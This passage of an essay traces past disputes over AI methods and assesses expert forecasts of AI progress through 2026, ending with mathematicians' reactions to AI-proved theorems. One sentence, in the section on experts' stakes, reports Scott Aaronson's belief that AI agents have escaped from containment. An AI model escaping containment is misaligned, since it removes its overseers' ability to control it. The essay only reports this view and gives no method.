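Olazaran also makes a bolder claim, that Minsky and Papert's case was no more rational than their opponents'. His method makes this conclusion hard to avoid, because it treats technical superiority as a result of how a dispute ends and therefore never as a cause. But his own interviews suggest that the evidence mattered. Researchers had tried for years to train several layers and had failed. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the navy, thought a bigger machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. It was reasonable to doubt the perceptron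 as it stood in 1969. The social explanation is most useful for understanding why researchers went from doubting one machine to rejecting a whole approach, since no theorem supported that step.

### Back-propagation and the revival

The missing training method was back-propagation. Paul Werbos developed a version in the 1970s but met resistance when he proposed using it for neural networks. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986. They replaced the on-off threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight changes the error E slightly. If a weight w affects an intermediate unit h, which affects the output y, calculus gives

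∂E/∂w = ∂E/∂y × ∂y/∂h × ∂h/∂w.

The program works out the factors nearest the output first and passes them back through the layers.

One early success was NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English. It looked at seven letters at a time and chose the sound of the middle one. After about 12 hours of training on a text of 1,024 words, it got 95% of the sounds right, and 78% on a new passage. DECtalk, a commercial program with handwritten rules, was better, but its makers had spent years on it, while NETtalk took a summer.

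A study that Olazaran cites estimated that the number of neural network researchers grew from 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. In a 1990 survey of 700 of them, three quarters had entered the field since 1984. Some had come from symbolic AI and many from physics, but the best-known opponents held out, and Minsky and Papert published new criticism in 1988. The revival depended heavily on newcomers, and it happened while the old opponents were still alive, contrary to what Planck's principle would suggest.

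Enthusiasm for neural networks also exceeded the results. In 1988, a DARPA manager told a conference that the technology was "more important than the atom bomb". A DARPA study had proposed spending $390 million over eight years, but the agency approved $33 million for a little over two.

### Statistics in speech and translation

Speech recognition had a similar dispute, in which linguists were the experts with the most to lose. Liberman's obituary *Fred Jelinek* (2010) begins with John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories. In 1966, a committee he chaired persuaded the American government to stop funding machine translation. Three years later, he published a letter comparing the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into petrol. He wrote that researchers built elaborate systems that failed for obscure reasons, and learned nothing definite from them.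 Most American companies and universities then left the field or restricted themselves to very small problems.

IBM started a speech group in 1972. According to Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, the company was worried that customers might one day have all the computing power they needed, and speech recognition promised to use a lot of it. Jelinek, who soon led the group, was an information theorist and treated speech as a message that had passed through a noisy channel. Given the sounds A, the program looks for the words W that make

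P(A | W) × P(W)

as large as possible. The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce those sounds. The second is the probability that anyone would say those words at all. "Two books" and "too books" sound the same, so the second factor has to decide between them.

The group estimated P(W) with a three-word n-gram model, modified so that sequences missing from its training text did not get a probability of zero:

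P(w) = λ₃ f(w | u, v) + λ₂ f(w | v) + λ₁ f(w).

Here u and v are the two preceding words, f is a frequency in the text, and the λs are positive weights that add up to 1. If the three-word sequence doesn't appear in the text, the other two terms can still give the word a nonzero probability.

In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky made a well-known argument against statistical models of language. Neither "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor the same words in reverse had probably ever occurred in English, so he argued that a statistical model would find them equally unlikely, though only the first is grammatical. In 1969 he called the probability of a sentence "an entirely useless" notion, in a passage that Ney (2012) quotes in *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*. His argument is sound against a program that only counts whole sentences, but a model can also learn which kinds of word tend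 to follow which. In 2000 Fernando Pereira built one that gave the grammatical sentence a probability about 200,000 times higher than its reverse.

IBM at first gave Jelinek three linguists. One of them promised to "just make a little grammar", never did, and went back to his old department with the other two. Jelinek later joked that his recogniser improved whenever he fired a linguist, a remark repeated in the National Academy of Engineering's *Frederick Jelinek 1932-2010* (2011). The joke makes him sound more hostile to grammar than he was. His group felt sure that a grammatical model would beat counting words, and in 1987 it paid for a large collection of English sentences marked with their structure. But the group wanted quantity more than expert judgement, and Lancaster housewives did the marking, directed by someone who had dropped out of school.

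Sceptics came to accept statistical methods because researchers changed how they compared their work. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a speech programme at DARPA in which every group used the same training data and the same automatic scoring. Many researchers complained that it was like being back in kindergarten. But the scores rose a little each year, which gave DARPA a reason to keep funding the work, and new groups could join without collecting their own data. Pierce had asked for experiments that people could learn from, and the programme provided them.

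Some opponents changed sides within about ten years. When Liberman suggested in the late 1970s that Ken Church, then a student at MIT, add probabilities to his grammar, Church quoted Richard Nixon: "We could kill him—but that would be wrong." In the 1980s Church was one of the leading advocates of statistical methods. When IBM applied these methods to translation in 1988, a conference reviewer objected that the crude force of computers was not science, but the conference accepted the paper. Jelinek, too, could be slow to accept other people's ideas. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, Michael Riley recalls that Jelinek was sceptical of a new speech recognition technique that Riley and Pereira had developed, but praised it some years later.

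### ImageNet, 2012

Researchers nearly rejected neural networks a second time, though Olazaran had ended his thesis confident that they would not. From the mid-1990s most of the machine-learning community preferred support vector machines, which separate two categories by finding the widest possible gap between them. Training one is a convex problem, so a program that keeps making small improvements is sure to reach the best solution. A neural network can have many solutions that no small change improves, and training may get stuck at a poor one.

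Yann LeCun, Hinton and a few others kept working on neural networks, with support from a Canadian research institute. One French computer-vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that nobody wanted to have lunch with LeCun when he visited the researcher's laboratory. LeCun would say that his ten-layer network did as well as the fashionable methods, and the researchers there would ask what was new about that. He would answer that there wasn't enough data. Both sides had a point, because support vector machines were very good on the small datasets of the time, and deep networks needed far more examples than anyone then had.

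The data came from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Li Fei-Fei and her colleagues had built by paying thousands of people online to sort them. An annual contest used 1.2 million of the pictures in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test image and scored an error if all were wrong. In October 2012 the winning network, AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky had built with Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The 16.4% often quoted for AlexNet is for a version without extra training images. The French researcher remembered the figures as 17% and 27%, and remembered the best of the other teams being less than one point apart.

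In his account, the leading vision researchers reacted with disbelief. They had spent years designing detectors for edges, corners and other features, and believed they should be able to explain why each step was there. Now an outsider had beaten them all with a network that nobody could explain, and ten years of refinement had been "more or less thrown out the window". Someone asked whether the network would still recognise an object that had moved within the picture. Krizhevsky didn't seem to understand the question, and LeCun answered it from the back of the room. Li asked LeCun whether these models were fundamentally different from the ones he had built in the 1980s, and he said they were exactly the same. That was a slight exaggeration, because Krizhevsky had added several improvements, but the main design was more than twenty years old.

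The opponents converted quickly. Most entries in the 2013 contest used deep networks, and in 2014 nearly all did. Most of the people who changed their minds had earlier ignored LeCun, so the change did not come from a new generation replacing an old one. The test was their own, and the margin was too big to be luck. They could also check the result themselves, because Krizhevsky had released his code and had trained the network in less than a week on two graphics cards made for computer games. Nobody had answered the complaint that the network was unintelligible, but vision researchers stopped treating it as a reason to reject a method, as language researchers would a few years later.

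### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

While neural networks were out of favour, researchers in symbolic AI offered a revolution of their own. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford told his former teachers that chess and logic were "toy problems" and that AI should take on real ones. He proposed to do this with expert systems, which used rules such as "if the patient has a fever, look for an infection". MYCIN, a Stanford system from the 1970s, used about 600 rules to diagnose infections and recommend drugs. In a blind trial on ten cases of meningitis, outside specialists judged 65% of its treatments acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for those of five members of Stanford's medical faculty. The computer company DEC saved millions of dollars a year by using another system, XCON, to work out which parts each customer's order needed. It was reasonable to expect more such successes, and by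 the mid-1980s large companies had their own AI departments and investors were rushing to fund the field.

Doubters thought expert systems would break down outside narrow subjects. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued since 1965 that human skill depends on a body, a situation and a great deal of background that nobody can write down as rules. In 1984 John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", pointed out that the expert system MYCIN would prescribe two weeks of an antibiotic for cholera. This would kill the bacteria, but the patient would have died of diarrhoea long before the course ended. That same year Minsky, who had been too pessimistic about neural networks, warned at a large AI conference that the excitement over expert systems would end in disappointment.

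It did, within about three years. No hospital adopted MYCIN for routine use. XCON grew to more than 10,000 rules, and DEC had to keep rewriting them as its products changed. Many expert systems also ran on special workstations that cost far more than the new personal computers. The market suddenly collapsed, and several AI companies went bankrupt. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project set out in 1984 to write down common-sense knowledge. According to Cardon and colleagues, everyone in AI admired the resulting system, but no one used it.

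Japan's Fifth Generation project was a larger investment in the same idea. In 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year programme to build computers that would reason by logic on many processors at once. The plans included machines that could hold a conversation, and translation with a 100,000-word vocabulary and 90% accuracy. Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that America might lose its lead in computing, and the United States, Britain and the European Community launched their own programmes.

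The ministry spent about $400 million. Its engineers built several parallel computers, and the fastest carried out more than 100 million logical steps a second, which met the lower end of their target. But they never got the machines to translate or converse. Meanwhile, ordinary processors had become so fast and cheap that few companies wanted special hardware for logic. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone, but there was little demand.

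The doubters were right about these programmes, but some drew too broad a conclusion. Dreyfus called his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, though his best arguments were about the limits of rules. Pierce had made a similar mistake when he wrote that a machine could not take general dictation without a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language, since Jelinek's successors built usable dictation programs that had neither.

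### What the lasting claims had in common

| Claim | Test | Could others reproduce the gains? | What it took to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical speech recognition | Same data and scoring for every group | Yes, year after year | Shared recordings and an ordinary research computer |
| Deep networks for images | Same images for every team | Yes, within a year | Two graphics cards and free code |
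| Expert systems | Separate trials, if any | Only in narrow subjects | Costly workstations and long interviews with experts |
| Fifth Generation | Mainly its own target for speed | Few people tried | Specially built parallel computers |

A shared test helped only when it was hard enough and measured something people wanted. ARPA's first speech-understanding project, which began in 1971, ended with an official announcement that it had met its goals. But by Jelinek's reckoning, its sentences came from an artificial grammar so restrictive that the program was in effect choosing between about two equally likely words at each point. Jelinek ran a rival project, but his group's first task was only somewhat harder, with about seven equally likely words at each point. The Fifth Generation engineers hit a speed target that turned out to matter to hardly anyone. MYCIN did well in a fair trial, but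 the trial covered only ten cases of one disease, so it showed little about the rest of medicine.

Because the gains were reproducible, opponents could find out for themselves that they were wrong. A vision researcher who distrusted Krizhevsky's result could download his code and run it on new pictures. Cheap tools let students and small laboratories do the same, so the number of people improving a successful method grew quickly. A doctor impressed by MYCIN, by contrast, could not extend it to heart disease without starting again with new experts and rules.

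These features are better for identifying claims that are ready to be accepted than ideas that will work later. Neural networks had none of the three in 1969, and in 2005 they had shared tests but no clear lead on them. A careful sceptic in either year would have been right about the existing networks, but giving up on the approach would have been a mistake. It still needed a training method in 1969, and more data and faster chips in 2005.

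## Which kinds of expertise help in judging AI progress?

In 2005 both LeCun and the vision researchers who ignored him were experts, so expert opinion could not have settled their dispute. Today's argument over AI involves a wider range of experts, because engineers, lawyers, mathematicians and professional forecasters all know something relevant. Since 2022 researchers have recorded the predictions of several such groups and compared them with what happened. Most groups underestimated the pace of progress. People who followed AI closely usually made smaller errors than skilled forecasters who did not, though this may only be because they were optimistic and progress happened to be fast.

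### Building, testing, forecasting and using

The engineers who train language models know which methods they tried and which failed, and those at the leading companies see new models before anyone else. A specialist in a field where people use AI, such as law or chemistry, can tell a good answer from one that only sounds good. Forecasters have practice in estimating probabilities from scattered evidence. Regular users see how well a model does ordinary work, including failures that don't show up in benchmarks.

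Which experts to ask depends on the claim. Members of a research community can best say whether its methods and standards have changed. Testing for a break in a trend takes skill with measurements, which a forecaster may have without knowing much about neural networks. Specialists and users are likely to be the first to notice when a model does something earlier models couldn't. Only people who study the internal workings of the networks have much chance of finding out whether the mechanism has changed.

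*The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), by the Cardiff University sociologists Collins and Evans, distinguished contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss it fluently with the people who do. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) returned to the origins of interactional expertise, an idea that grew partly out of Harry Collins's fieldwork among physicists searching for gravitational waves. Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* mentions more than three decades of this fieldwork. In 2006 Collins and one of these physicists answered the same seven technical questions, and nine others tried to tell who was who. Seven couldn't decide, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

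Neither kind of expertise requires formal qualifications. Collins and Evans re-examined Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, where rain deposited radioactive caesium after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Government scientists expected restrictions on selling sheep to last about three weeks, because they assumed the soil would bind the caesium, as clay does. The peaty soil of the hills did not, and some restrictions lasted for decades. The farmers had no training in radioactivity, but they knew how sheep graze on those hills, and the scientists made avoidable mistakes by ignoring this knowledge.

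Expertise is also limited to a field, and experts don't always notice when a question goes beyond theirs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because neural networks would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists this as a failed prediction. Hinton knew as much as anyone about networks that recognise images, but reading images is only part of a radiologist's job.

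### Confidence and distance

Donald MacKenzie (1998), a sociologist who had studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, called it an oversimplification in *The Certainty Trough* to expect the people closest to a technology to trust it most. He drew a rough graph of uncertainty against distance from where the knowledge is produced. Uncertainty is high among the engineers who produce the accuracy figures and know how many assumptions went into them. It is lower among people who are committed to the technology but only use the figures, and it rises again among outsiders who distrust the whole enterprise. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, was one of these outsiders. He preferred bombers, and he made the doubtful accuracy of missiles an issue in his campaign.

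If AI follows the same pattern, the most confident people should be executives, investors and keen customers, who rely on test scores they didn't produce. METR's evaluators should be less sure, and their warnings about their own time-horizon estimates suggest they are.

The trough describes how sure people are, not how often they are right. A researcher focused on a measurement's flaws can miss a trend that is obvious to people further from the work.

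### Arguments over who is an expert

Boundary-work is the American sociologist Thomas Gieryn's name for the way scientists draw a line between science and everything else. Gieryn (1983) argued in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* that the line helps scientists gain authority and careers, deny both to people they call pseudoscientists, and keep politicians out of their research. Scientists may also move the line to suit their opponent. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall, one of Gieryn's examples, described science as practical and grounded in observation when he argued against churchmen, but as theory pursued for its own sake when he argued against engineers.

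A recent case concerns superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting mainly political and economic events. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters, with one from the company Cassi AI in the lead. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the comparison left out the team discussions and revisions that are part of how superforecasters work. Its chief executive, Warren Hatch, added that the human forecasts were two years old and that the AI systems had answered different questions. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, he also proposed putting the "armchair pundits" aside and holding a proper competition.

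This is boundary-work, because Good Judgment is defining real forecasting as what its own people do. The objections could still be correct. Good Judgment cites a randomised trial in which teams beat individuals, and comparing scores on different questions requires assumptions about which were harder. The complaint about old forecasts doesn't apply to the tie between professionals and AI systems on Metaculus in summer 2026. Hatch's proposal counts in his favour, since he might lose the competition.

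### How expertise hinders and helps

Specialists learn which methods have worked in their field, and may then find it hard to believe that something can work without them. Many AI researchers assumed that people would have to build the link between words and meanings into a machine. Fortune (2026), in an excerpt from a book by Robert Wright, quotes a 2018 lecture in which Hinton said that a system did much better with "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever". He then corrected himself, saying that the system had plenty of linguistic knowledge but people hadn't put it there. Researchers who had spent years writing grammars had more reason than most to find this hard to believe.

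Knowledge of AI also goes out of date quickly. Princeton CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype* is a conversation between the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Melanie Mitchell. One of the two describes playing rock-paper-scissors with each new chatbot and letting it go first, so that it always loses. When asked to explain the losses, the chatbot suggests that the winner can read robot minds, missing the fact that going first reveals its move. Few casual users would think of such a revealing test. But the editors had to add a note that a newer image generator no longer made a different mistake the two had discussed. An expert who tested a model two years ago has good evidence about that model but not much about its successors.

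Experts may also have a stake in their own skills, as the superforecasters do, or in what they have said before. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is unusually frank about this. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and many colleagues said they would start to worry when AI agents escaped from containment and solved Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. He thinks both have now happened, and he has changed his mind. He is scathing about people who respond to each success by claiming that nobody ever doubted it and then naming a new test.

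A mathematician can tell whether a proof contains a new idea, which most users can't. But tasks that are hard for people are not always hard for machines, so a specialist who is excellent at judging answers may still be poor at predicting when a machine will produce them. For example, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* cites a study in which biology experts and superforecasters both drastically underestimated how much AI would help people with biological work.

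Regular users avoid some of these errors because they work with current models, but they are bad at judging how much the models help them. In an early 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on their own projects, and METR decided at random when they could use AI. They took 19% longer with it, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since, so the 19% is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a reason to be cautious about more recent testimonials. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that the OpenAI survey asked 250 people to imagine a future discovery and did not measure whether AI had sped up any research.

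### What AI researchers believed about scaling

In May and June 2022, before ChatGPT, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked language researchers for their opinions on disputed questions and to guess how many of their peers would agree. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) analyses the answers of 327 people who had each published at least two papers in the field's main venues in about three years. They were about 5% of those who qualified.

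One statement was that scaling up established techniques, with all the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in language processing. Only 17% agreed, but the average guess was that 47% would. This 30-point error was the largest in the survey.

Respondents made the opposite mistake about older ideas. Half thought some important problems would require explicit linguistic structure, and 61% expected at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 to draw on fairly recent linguistics or cognitive science. Respondents underestimated support for these views by 12 to 19 points. On other subjects, their guesses about their colleagues were accurate. For example, 51% thought a model trained only on text could in some sense understand language, and the average guess was 49%.

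Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of scaling did not reflect what most of the community thought. Respondents' confidence in their guesses about the community's views was also a poor guide to accuracy. Those who were "completely confident" were off by 20.9 points on average, while the "slightly confident" did best, at 18.5 points. So a claim about what the field believes is weak evidence unless it is based on a survey, even when it comes from someone in the field.

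The sample was not typical of the field. People in the United States made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the main professional association, and more respondents heard about the survey through Twitter than in any other way. Among respondents in the United States, 61% thought that a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe. Researchers in both places read the same papers, so something besides technical evidence was probably influencing their answers.

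Nobody can yet say whether the 17% were right, because the statement covers a whole century. A milder opinion from the same survey looks good in hindsight: 57% agreed that recent large models were a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can match people at any intellectual task.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence got a more pessimistic result when it surveyed 475 people, two thirds of them mainly academics, for a report on the future of the field (AAAI 2025). Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports that 76% thought scaling up language models was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, but the question asked about current AI approaches in general. Just over half of the respondents chose to answer questions about reasoning. In 61.8% of their estimates,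 symbolic methods would have to make up at least half of the techniques in a system that reasoned as well as a person.

These answers are hard to score as well. Researchers have no agreed test for AGI, and people could dispute whether the reinforcement learning behind the agents of 2026 counted as a current approach in early 2025. AAAI has also long included many researchers in symbolic AI. Their high estimates may come from knowing what symbolic methods can do, or from having spent their careers on them.

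### Forecasts compared with outcomes

Forecasts with numbers and dates are easier to judge. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts debated threats to humanity and estimated probabilities. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Four of them concerned AI performance on well-known tests, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results.

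| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions on long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups were far too pessimistic about AI, and the superforecasters were worse. The last column shows how strongly each result favours the experts:

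ratio = probability the experts gave ÷ probability the superforecasters gave.

The same burst of progress produced all four results, so together they are little more evidence than one of them would be alone. Multiplying their ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that calculation is valid only if the results are independent.

People who followed AI closely did better over a shorter period. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey about the coming year, most of them early in their careers and worried about AI. Their median forecasts were nearly exact for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (40% against an actual 40.7%), and for a set of machine-learning research problems. The medians were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test and 7 points too high on a test of repairing software. Their biggest error was expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI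 to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI, extended the comparison to October 2026 by checking his own and other people's forecasts against 18 months of results. Some of the forecasts came from a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, which Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

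The size of the error varied widely between questions. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. In August 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, guessed that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September.

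AI researchers made their worst forecast about mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than a thousand of them was that AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had predicted this in July 2025, and Gary Marcus had called the prediction "pure fantasy". Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

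Company leaders were the exception, tending to be slightly too optimistic. Todd estimated that things they promised within six months took between six and eighteen. This seems to conflict with the AI Forecast Ledger, where only one of the five prominent predictions settled so far came true. The other four were all too optimistic, and three came from company leaders, including Sam Altman's forecast that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Much of the difference comes from the scoring, because the Ledger marks a prediction as failed if it misses its date by a month, whereas Todd asked how late it was. The Ledger also collects only the most prominent predictions, which cautious people seldom make.

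The scenario *AI 2027*, which many readers found absurdly fast, also overestimated the pace of AI progress, but not by much. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, a figure they later revised to 75%. At 75%, a change they expected to take a year would take sixteen months.

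The loudest sceptics also have a poor forecasting record. Luu checked the predictions of Ed Zitron, a widely cited critic of the industry, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue rose by 22% in both 2024 and 2025. In 2022 Luu had reviewed the predictions of well-known futurists and found them generally wrong too.

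### Knowledge or optimism?

When progress is fast, anyone who predicted it looks like a good forecaster, including people who predict fast progress in everything. The 2022 tournament provides a partial check, because participants also made forecasts about climate technology, which progressed slowly. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

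The experts were again more optimistic, and this time their optimism made them less accurate. Across all the settled questions, the two groups did almost equally well. Part of the experts' advantage on AI may therefore come from a general tendency to be optimistic about their own field.

Optimism is not the whole explanation. Among the 421 people who made forecasts for 2025, all of whom knew something about AI, those who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others but were no more accurate. AI researchers have not always underestimated the pace of progress, either. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* grades an earlier survey in which AI experts estimated when machines would reach 32 milestones, and concludes that on the whole they got it "just right".

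Todd's account of his own errors also suggests that knowledge mattered. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread benchmark scores, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as tiny when it can represent as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected both mistakes. He could make both corrections by looking more carefully at the measurements, without becoming more hopeful about AI in general.

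In the 2022 tournament, a formula that simply extended the existing trend did about as well as the experts. Neither individual forecasters nor the median of all their forecasts beat it, partly because many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly, and such a formula works well for those. To use one for AI in early 2025, a forecaster first had to choose which trend to extend, and that required knowing why progress had sped up.

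Accurate forecasts over three years are also weak evidence of good judgement over thirty. The Forecasting Research Institute found no relation between people's accuracy on the settled questions and their beliefs about risks later in the century. Its next batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. If AI keeps advancing quickly, the results may again favour optimists, whether or not they understood the reasons for the recent speed. A slow year or two would be more informative, because those who did understand should see it coming, unlike those who were merely hopeful.

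## Mathematicians and AI in 2026

AI researchers had made their worst forecasts about mathematics. From May 2026, mathematicians faced one AI result after another in their field, and many responded in writing. Few denied that AI could prove important theorems. Most of the argument was about whether a proof that nobody understands is worth having, and about how the companies behaved.

### The unit distance problem

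In May one of OpenAI's models disproved a conjecture that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of dots can be exactly one unit apart when n dots are placed on a flat sheet. A row of dots one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives nearly 2n. A grid with a spacing of a fifth of a unit gives about 6n, because each dot far from the edge has 12 others exactly one unit away. Four of them lie along the grid lines, and the other eight exist because 3² + 4² = 5².

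Erdős showed that a well-chosen grid gives at least

n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so that the best possible exponent also sinks towards 1. The model found arrangements, for arbitrarily large n, whose exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. The proof used advanced number theory, according to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026), though the question looks like plain geometry.

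OpenAI published the unit distance proof with a companion paper by nine mathematicians. One of them, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, said in a New York Times report quoted by New Savanna (2026) that he would accept the result for any journal without hesitation. Aaronson (2026), in *On hope*, complains that persistent commenters on his blog still insisted AI had not solved the unit distance problem or anything else important. With nine experts vouching for the proof, that looks like resistance, but a few blog commenters are poor evidence of what mathematicians thought.

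### The Leiden Declaration

Two weeks later, on 2 June, a group of 16 mathematicians, computer scientists and scholars who study mathematics published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026). They had been drafting it since a conference in Leiden the previous September. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people signed it.

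The Declaration first places AI among the technologies that have repeatedly changed mathematics, and says AI may already have opened "a significant chapter in this long history". It then lists five values that the group wants to protect. A proof should give both certainty and understanding. Results should have authors who take the credit and the responsibility. Anyone should be able to check an argument without a company's secret knowledge or equipment. Mathematicians should judge work by shared standards of depth and difficulty, and choose their own problems.

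The threats in the Declaration correspond to these values. AI produces wrong proofs that look right, and uses published work without citing it. Universities may start to reward people for using AI whether or not it helps. Companies announce results by press release, before other mathematicians can examine them, and may draw research towards the problems machines are good at. Most of these threats concern proof, credit, incentives and autonomy. Very few depend on AI being weak, and several grow as AI improves.

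The phrase that made the headlines, "Don't believe the hype", comes from a short passage of the Declaration that advises governments. The passage warns that companies have a commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do, and recommends asking experts, including mathematicians. It doesn't name anything that AI can't do, but it is still the most outdated part of the Declaration. The Declaration states that it reflects the technology as of May 2026, and an official who concluded in June that the companies were exaggerating about mathematics would have been badly prepared for the developments of October.

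Many journalists read the Declaration as a frightened reply to the Erdős result. Michael Harris of Columbia University, one of the 16, rejected this on his blog Silicon Reckoner, in *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics* (2026). The group had been discussing the date for more than a month and had no warning of OpenAI's announcement. Harris wrote that the emotion behind the text, at least for some of the group, was outrage or disgust, not fear. Neither fear nor outrage is evidence, but the outrage was about the companies' conduct, which can be outrageous whether or not their models are good.

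Mathematicians could sign the Declaration and still think highly of the models. Harris (2026) reports in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that Terence Tao of UCLA, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, endorsed it. A week before the Declaration came out, OpenAI had posted a video in which Tao praised what its products could do for research. According to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), Harris thought it unhealthy that people kept turning to Tao as the voice of mathematics.

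### July to September

By July somebody had used Anthropic's model Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dated from 1939. The conjecture concerns rules that use polynomials to move every point to a new point. One such rule moves (x, y, z) to (x + y², y, z), and subtracting y² from the first coordinate undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same everywhere and not zero, another polynomial rule undoes the first. Fable's counterexample is a rule with a constant, nonzero determinant that no other rule can undo.

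Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify, but a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. Nobody had to trust a company or read a long proof to confirm it, so most of the Declaration's reasons for doubting AI mathematics did not apply.

OpenAI announced ten more results on 1 August. Two weeks later Collas (2026), a mathematician at Kyoto University, published *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*. He accepted that models were solving old problems for a few thousand dollars each, but argued that his colleagues were mourning the wrong thing. In his view, theorems and proofs were always the "residue" of mathematics, and its product is human understanding.

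On 28 August OpenAI began training a new model, which soon solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations that describe how liquids and gases flow. By 21 September it had solved more than 100 other open problems. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) admits that the pace surprised the company's mathematicians.

The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) announced in September that it would protect mathematics "from the jaws of AI companies". Its members promise not to work for those companies and not to publish text that a model wrote. They can also promise not to use AI in their research at all, but this is optional. The association had 808 members in early October, according to its *Members* page, and 1,008 on 21 October, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026). About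 two thirds had promised not to use AI in their research.

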